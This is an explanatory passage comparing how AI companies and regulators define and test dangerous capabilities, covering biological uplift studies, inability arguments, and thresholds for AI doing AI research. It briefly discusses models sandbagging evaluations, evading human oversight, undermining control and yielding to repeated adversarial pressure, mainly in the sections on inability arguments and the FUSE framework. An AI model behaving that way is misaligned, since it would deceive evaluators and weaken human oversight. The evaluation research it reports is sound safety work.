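The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. An AI system reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach, sets a similar "High" threshold. A model meets it if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what they could have done with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model meets the threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) if it helps actors with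 low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

All three companies therefore use "capability" to mean what people can do with a model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* excludes studies of this kind from capability evaluation, because they treat the AI's help as an intervention and measure its effect on human subjects. Under that definition, capability evaluations alone can give only indirect evidence about whether a model has reached the company's biological threshold.

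Other thresholds concern what a model does by itself. The table compares several of them:

| Threshold | Who or what must succeed | Conditions | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, helped by a system | No baseline stated | No rate |
| OpenAI, High, biology | Novices, helped by a model | Compared with 2021 tools | No rate |
| Google DeepMind, biology and related weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios, compared with no generative AI | Enough to add severe expected harm |
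| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | A model with tools | No human intervention | In "many" well-protected systems |
| Google DeepMind, manipulation | A model talking to people | High-stakes situations | "Systematically" |
| Anthropic, AI research | Models in place of all its research staff | At most about five times the cost | No rate |

None of these thresholds specifies how often a model must succeed at a task to count as capable of it. Google DeepMind's comes closest because it refers to expected harm, so a rare success can count if the damage would be great enough. Suppose a model raised an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths per attempt would rise by 90, but the attacker would still nearly always fail, so a tester might well conclude that the model does not "enable" the attack.

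Companies also measure uplift against different baselines. For weapons of a new kind, Anthropic asks whether the model would let a well-funded team do what, with the best AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model might add little to what people could do with those earlier models but a lot to what they could do in 2021. Two companies using different baselines could therefore disagree about how much uplift a model provides, even if they agree about everything it does.

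One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on both a model's capabilities and where it is used. It covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The same model could meet the threshold when used inside an AI company but not when run on a hobbyist's laptop.

### European and international definitions

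CSET describes the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code separates what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). According to the law firm BCLP, the capabilities it lists as sources of risk include attacking computer systems and evading human oversight, and the propensities include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance.

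The Code counts reliability among the propensities, which affects whether a model is said to have a capability. If a model writes working attack code once in a hundred attempts, a reader of the Code could say that it has the capability but exercises it unreliably. Harding and Sharadin build reliability into their definition of ability, so a reader who follows them would say that the model lacks the ability, at least under those conditions.

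The Code has a further category, *affordances*, for what a model's surroundings make possible, such as its access to tools and computing power, how a company releases it, and how closely people supervise it. So although the Code regulates models, this category and the rules for testing also cover much of what this terminology assigns to the system. As the Future of Life Institute quotes the rules, testers have to match the model's expected context of use, for instance by adjusting tools, rate limits and the computation available for each answer. They must also minimise deception by the model during the test. The Code sets no common success rate, and companies that sign it define their own levels of risk.

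The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, defines capabilities more broadly, as the range of tasks or functions an AI system can perform and how competently it can perform them. This definition attributes capabilities to the system and treats competence as a matter of degree, but doesn't specify the conditions under which the system performs. The report's glossary defines emergent behaviour as the ability of AI systems to act in ways that their developers or users did not explicitly program or intend, which is close to the untrained sense. This entry uses "ability" to define "emergent", though both words are disputed, and it would cover harmless surprises as well as dangerous ones.

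Bengio's own note in the report uses "capabilities" more strictly, to mean more than success on a benchmark. It reports early results in which OpenAI's o3 did far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning, but adds that there was no public information about the model's "real-world capabilities", particularly on open-ended tasks.

### Arguing that a model is safe because it is unable

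The easiest way to justify releasing a model is to show that it couldn't do serious harm even if somebody wanted it to. Safety researchers call this an *inability argument*. OpenAI relied on one until 2025, when it wrote that its models' limitations had so far made it confident that they were safe to deploy. Google DeepMind's rules include one too. If its assessment finds that a model hasn't reached any threshold, the company accepts the risk on the grounds that the model "should not possess the capabilities required".

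Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. To cause a certain kind of severe harm, a model would need a certain ability.
2. Any model with that ability would be able to pass a particular test.
3. The testers searched well enough that a model able to pass would have done so.
4. The model did not pass.
5. The model therefore lacks the ability and cannot cause that harm.

When a model fails a test for an ability, testers have observed that the ability was "not shown". Calling it "absent" is an inference that also depends on the choice of test and the quality of the search. Suppose testers initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has an ability, and their search would find it 80 per cent of the time if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the chance is still about 8 per cent. If the search would find the ability only 40 per cent of the time, the chance after finding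 nothing is about 20 per cent, although the published score may be the same.

Companies know that their tests can miss capabilities. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the highest settings and the best available surrounding software, and still regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Because a lower bound cannot by itself show that a capability is absent, an internal advisory group judges all the evidence. Google DeepMind instead sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach some time before the dangerous level. This margin helps only if models do not improve too quickly between tests. Anthropic (2026) recalls that an early version of its policy required a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, but that its tests were not designed to establish that margin and its methods could not confidently predict it. In the same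 review, from 2024, the company found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

A model may also fail a test on purpose, which OpenAI calls *sandbagging*. OpenAI describes it as both an ability and a propensity, since the model must be able to recognise a test or respond differently to it, and must also tend to do so. If testers suspect sandbagging, the company's policy is to find a method that overcomes it or use a cautiously high estimate of what the model could have scored.

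As models improve, the argument usually fails for another reason. The model passes the tests, but the tests only approximate the dangerous task, so the results don't establish whether the model has the dangerous ability. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, instead of relying on that decision alone.

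On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI did not claim to have seen Astra do either of these things.

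The difference affected OpenAI's response, because the *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to halt further development of a model that has reached the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and continued developing the model under the new controls. Whether these measures were enough depends partly on how one interprets the Critical threshold, and nobody has shown whether Astra has crossed it.

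Google DeepMind has written this uncertainty into a definition. A model reaches its threshold for stealth and situational awareness if, without extra protections, the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. Whether a model reaches the threshold therefore depends partly on how good the tests are, and a better test could move a model back below it without any change to the model. This gives companies a good incentive to improve their tests, because weak tests prolong the expense of protections, whereas they would delay it if companies had to act only once danger had been shown.

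### Virology questions and laboratory work

In biology, two careful studies from 2025 seem to point in opposite directions. Götting and colleagues (2025) worked with dozens of virologists to write the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, with text and images, about practical problems in laboratory work. An answer is correct only if it includes all the true statements and none of the false ones. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent, better than 94 per cent of the virologists.

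With 322 questions, chance alone gives o3's score a margin of about five percentage points either way, which is small beside its lead of nearly 22 points. It is less certain what the lead means. An "expert-level" score here doesn't imply dependable advice, because o3 got more than half of the questions wrong, and the experts did worse because the questions were meant to be hard even for them. A beginner may also be less likely than a virologist to notice a bad answer and try something else.

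Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that benchmarks don't measure hands-on skill or whether novices can get expert-level help from a model and apply it over a long task. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. They registered their design in advance and fixed their statistical analysis before learning who had been in which group.

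The main measure was completion of a core set of tasks, which four of the 77 participants with AI achieved (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent; p = 0.76). With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a large effect. By a rough calculation, the true difference could lie between about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group and six in favour of the group with AI, so the result does not rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate.

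Other results lean slightly towards a benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it is a reason not to take the lack of a significant difference as evidence that AI made no difference.

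The studies do not contradict each other:

| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| o3 answered hard questions about virology work better than most virologists | Yes, from the virology test |
| Models of mid-2025 greatly increased the share of novices who finished the core tasks | No, from the trial |
| Those models gave novices no help | Neither study shows this |
| Those models helped trained biologists | Neither study tested this |
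| Current models do not help novices much | Neither study tested this |

All three companies' thresholds are closer to what the trial measured than to what the virology test measured, because they concern what people can do with a model's help rather than how well the model answers questions. The trial's comparison with the internet alone also resembles the baselines that OpenAI and Google DeepMind use. But the trial took place in the summer of 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared. Repeating a written test on each new model takes days, while a laboratory trial takes months. A company that waited for a trial would always be judging an old model, so it has to use the written test and say how uncertain it is to infer laboratory performance from written answers.

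Repeating the trial with current models would show whether that step has become easier. The trial would need several hundred participants in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from, say, 6 to 12 per cent. Counting intermediate steps as well as complete successes would give more information from fewer people, for the same reason that partial credit shows improvement that exact-match scoring misses.

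### Scoring knowledge, refusal and harm separately

A regulator cannot learn from either study whether a model would agree to help. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an adversary progress along a path to misuse. The adversary has a general scientific education but no expertise or laboratory, and can use the model only through its ordinary commercial interface. The researchers compared 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, and scored each one separately on the stages of that path.

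*Knowledge* comes from 3,773 multiple-choice questions. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly among four options, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty should answer correctly 62.5 per cent of the time. Most of the questions concern ordinary science, and only 304 deal with specific hazards. Scores on those 304 rank the models in much the same order but are nearly four percentage points lower on average, so the full score somewhat overstates most models' knowledge of hazards.

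*Defence* measures how well a model resists pressure from another AI over five rounds in each of 298 scenarios. Scores ranged from 60.2 out of 100 for DeepSeek-V3 to 99.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8. Repeated pressure can change a model's response. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused one hazardous request at first but gave a complete answer by the fifth round.

*Harm* measures how usable a model's answers to 200 open questions are, counting only the questions it answered. This severity score is hard to interpret alone. Suppose one model answers 10 per cent of dangerous questions with an average severity of 70, and another answers 50 per cent with an average severity of 40. The expected severity per question is 7 for the first model and 20 for the second, although the first model's answers are more severe on average. Jin and colleagues therefore always report severity together with the share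 of questions a model did not answer.

Models with similar knowledge differed greatly in defence, and when models with strong defence did comply, their answers were no less usable. Across releases spanning 41 months, knowledge rose in every family of models, defence rose in only some, and severity varied by no more than 8.6 points. Whether newer models are more dangerous therefore depends on the measure and, for defence, on the family.

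A score that seems to describe a model may also reflect the software around it. For one of the models, 78.6 per cent of the turns in the defence test came back empty, apparently because such software had blocked them. The main defence score counts an empty reply as a successful refusal, so it measures the model and its filter together. Jin and colleagues also report scores that separate the two.

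Philosophers and psychologists might object to counting refusal as part of a capability. On the conditional analysis, a refusal is not an attempt, and Voudouris and colleagues would call it a propensity. The objection is mostly about the label, since FUSE keeps the scores separate. But it would matter if a regulator set a limit on "dangerous capability" as a whole, because a developer could meet the limit by training the model to refuse more, without removing any knowledge.

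The framework has other limits. An AI judge scored defence and harm. It ranked answers roughly as three human experts did, but its scores were about 24 points higher for defence and 18 points higher for harm, so the researchers use them only to compare models, not to estimate absolute risk. The framework also leaves out laboratory work, so a model with an alarming profile might still have made little difference to the novices in the trial.

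### Three measures of AI doing AI research

Companies also treat the ability to do AI research as dangerous, because it could speed up the arrival of every other dangerous ability. There are at least three ways to measure it, and their results can seem to conflict.

Suppose a company estimates that its models lead a quarter of its research work, while its index of model capability goes on rising at the same rate as before. In a separate test, the models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they have not seen, and achieve only a tenth of its gain. All three results could be correct, because they answer different questions:

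| Measure | Result in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the research work that models lead | 25% | How do people and AI divide the work? |
| Growth of the capability index | Steady | Is AI progress faster than before? |
| Share of the human method's gain that models achieve | 10% | Can a model make a good discovery by itself? |

AI models can lead a large share of the work without making progress much faster. If the quarter that models led took no time and everything else took as long as before, the company would finish only 1.33 times as fast, since 1 / 0.75 = 1.33. The real effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time and experiments have to wait for computers. It could also be larger if AI speeds up the work that people lead.

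The index is closer to what people fear, but it cannot isolate AI's contribution. Progress might have slowed without AI, so a steady rate could hide a real effect. Faster progress may also come from more computation or a larger staff rather than from AI, as Anthropic recognises in its policy.

The invention test gives the most direct evidence about independent discovery, but only on one problem and with a limited budget. As with other such tests, failure doesn't prove inability, because a better search might have found more. The test also goes out of date, because the human method may be in a newer model's training data, which would make its score weaker evidence about invention.

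The companies' thresholds differ in which of these measurements they require. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In April 2026 it clarified that doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years' gain, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Models that led a quarter of the work would be well short of full replacement, and their share would not show whether the speed of progress had doubled.

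OpenAI's High threshold is much lower. A model reaches it when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. How people and AI divide the work is relevant evidence of that effect. For its Critical threshold, OpenAI would look for an AI research scientist better than any human, or for a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

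One of Google DeepMind's thresholds is crossed only if a model has "been used to accelerate AI development", making progress substantially faster than in the past. A model that could do this but had never been used for it would not qualify, whatever tests showed, although it would have the ability on the conditional analysis. The company justifies measuring its own progress by arguing that outsiders are unlikely to put significantly more effort than it does into using AI for AI research. This argument is a better answer to the usual worry about poor elicitation here than it would be for weapons, where attackers may try harder than testers. But the measurement detects the acceleration only once it has begun, so a separate threshold is based on whether a model *can* fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

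A model could fail the invention test and still help a company cross one of the thresholds based on speed. If it shortened every routine step, the pace of progress might double even though all the important ideas still came from people. A model that invented one excellent training method might hardly change the pace at a company without enough computers to test it.
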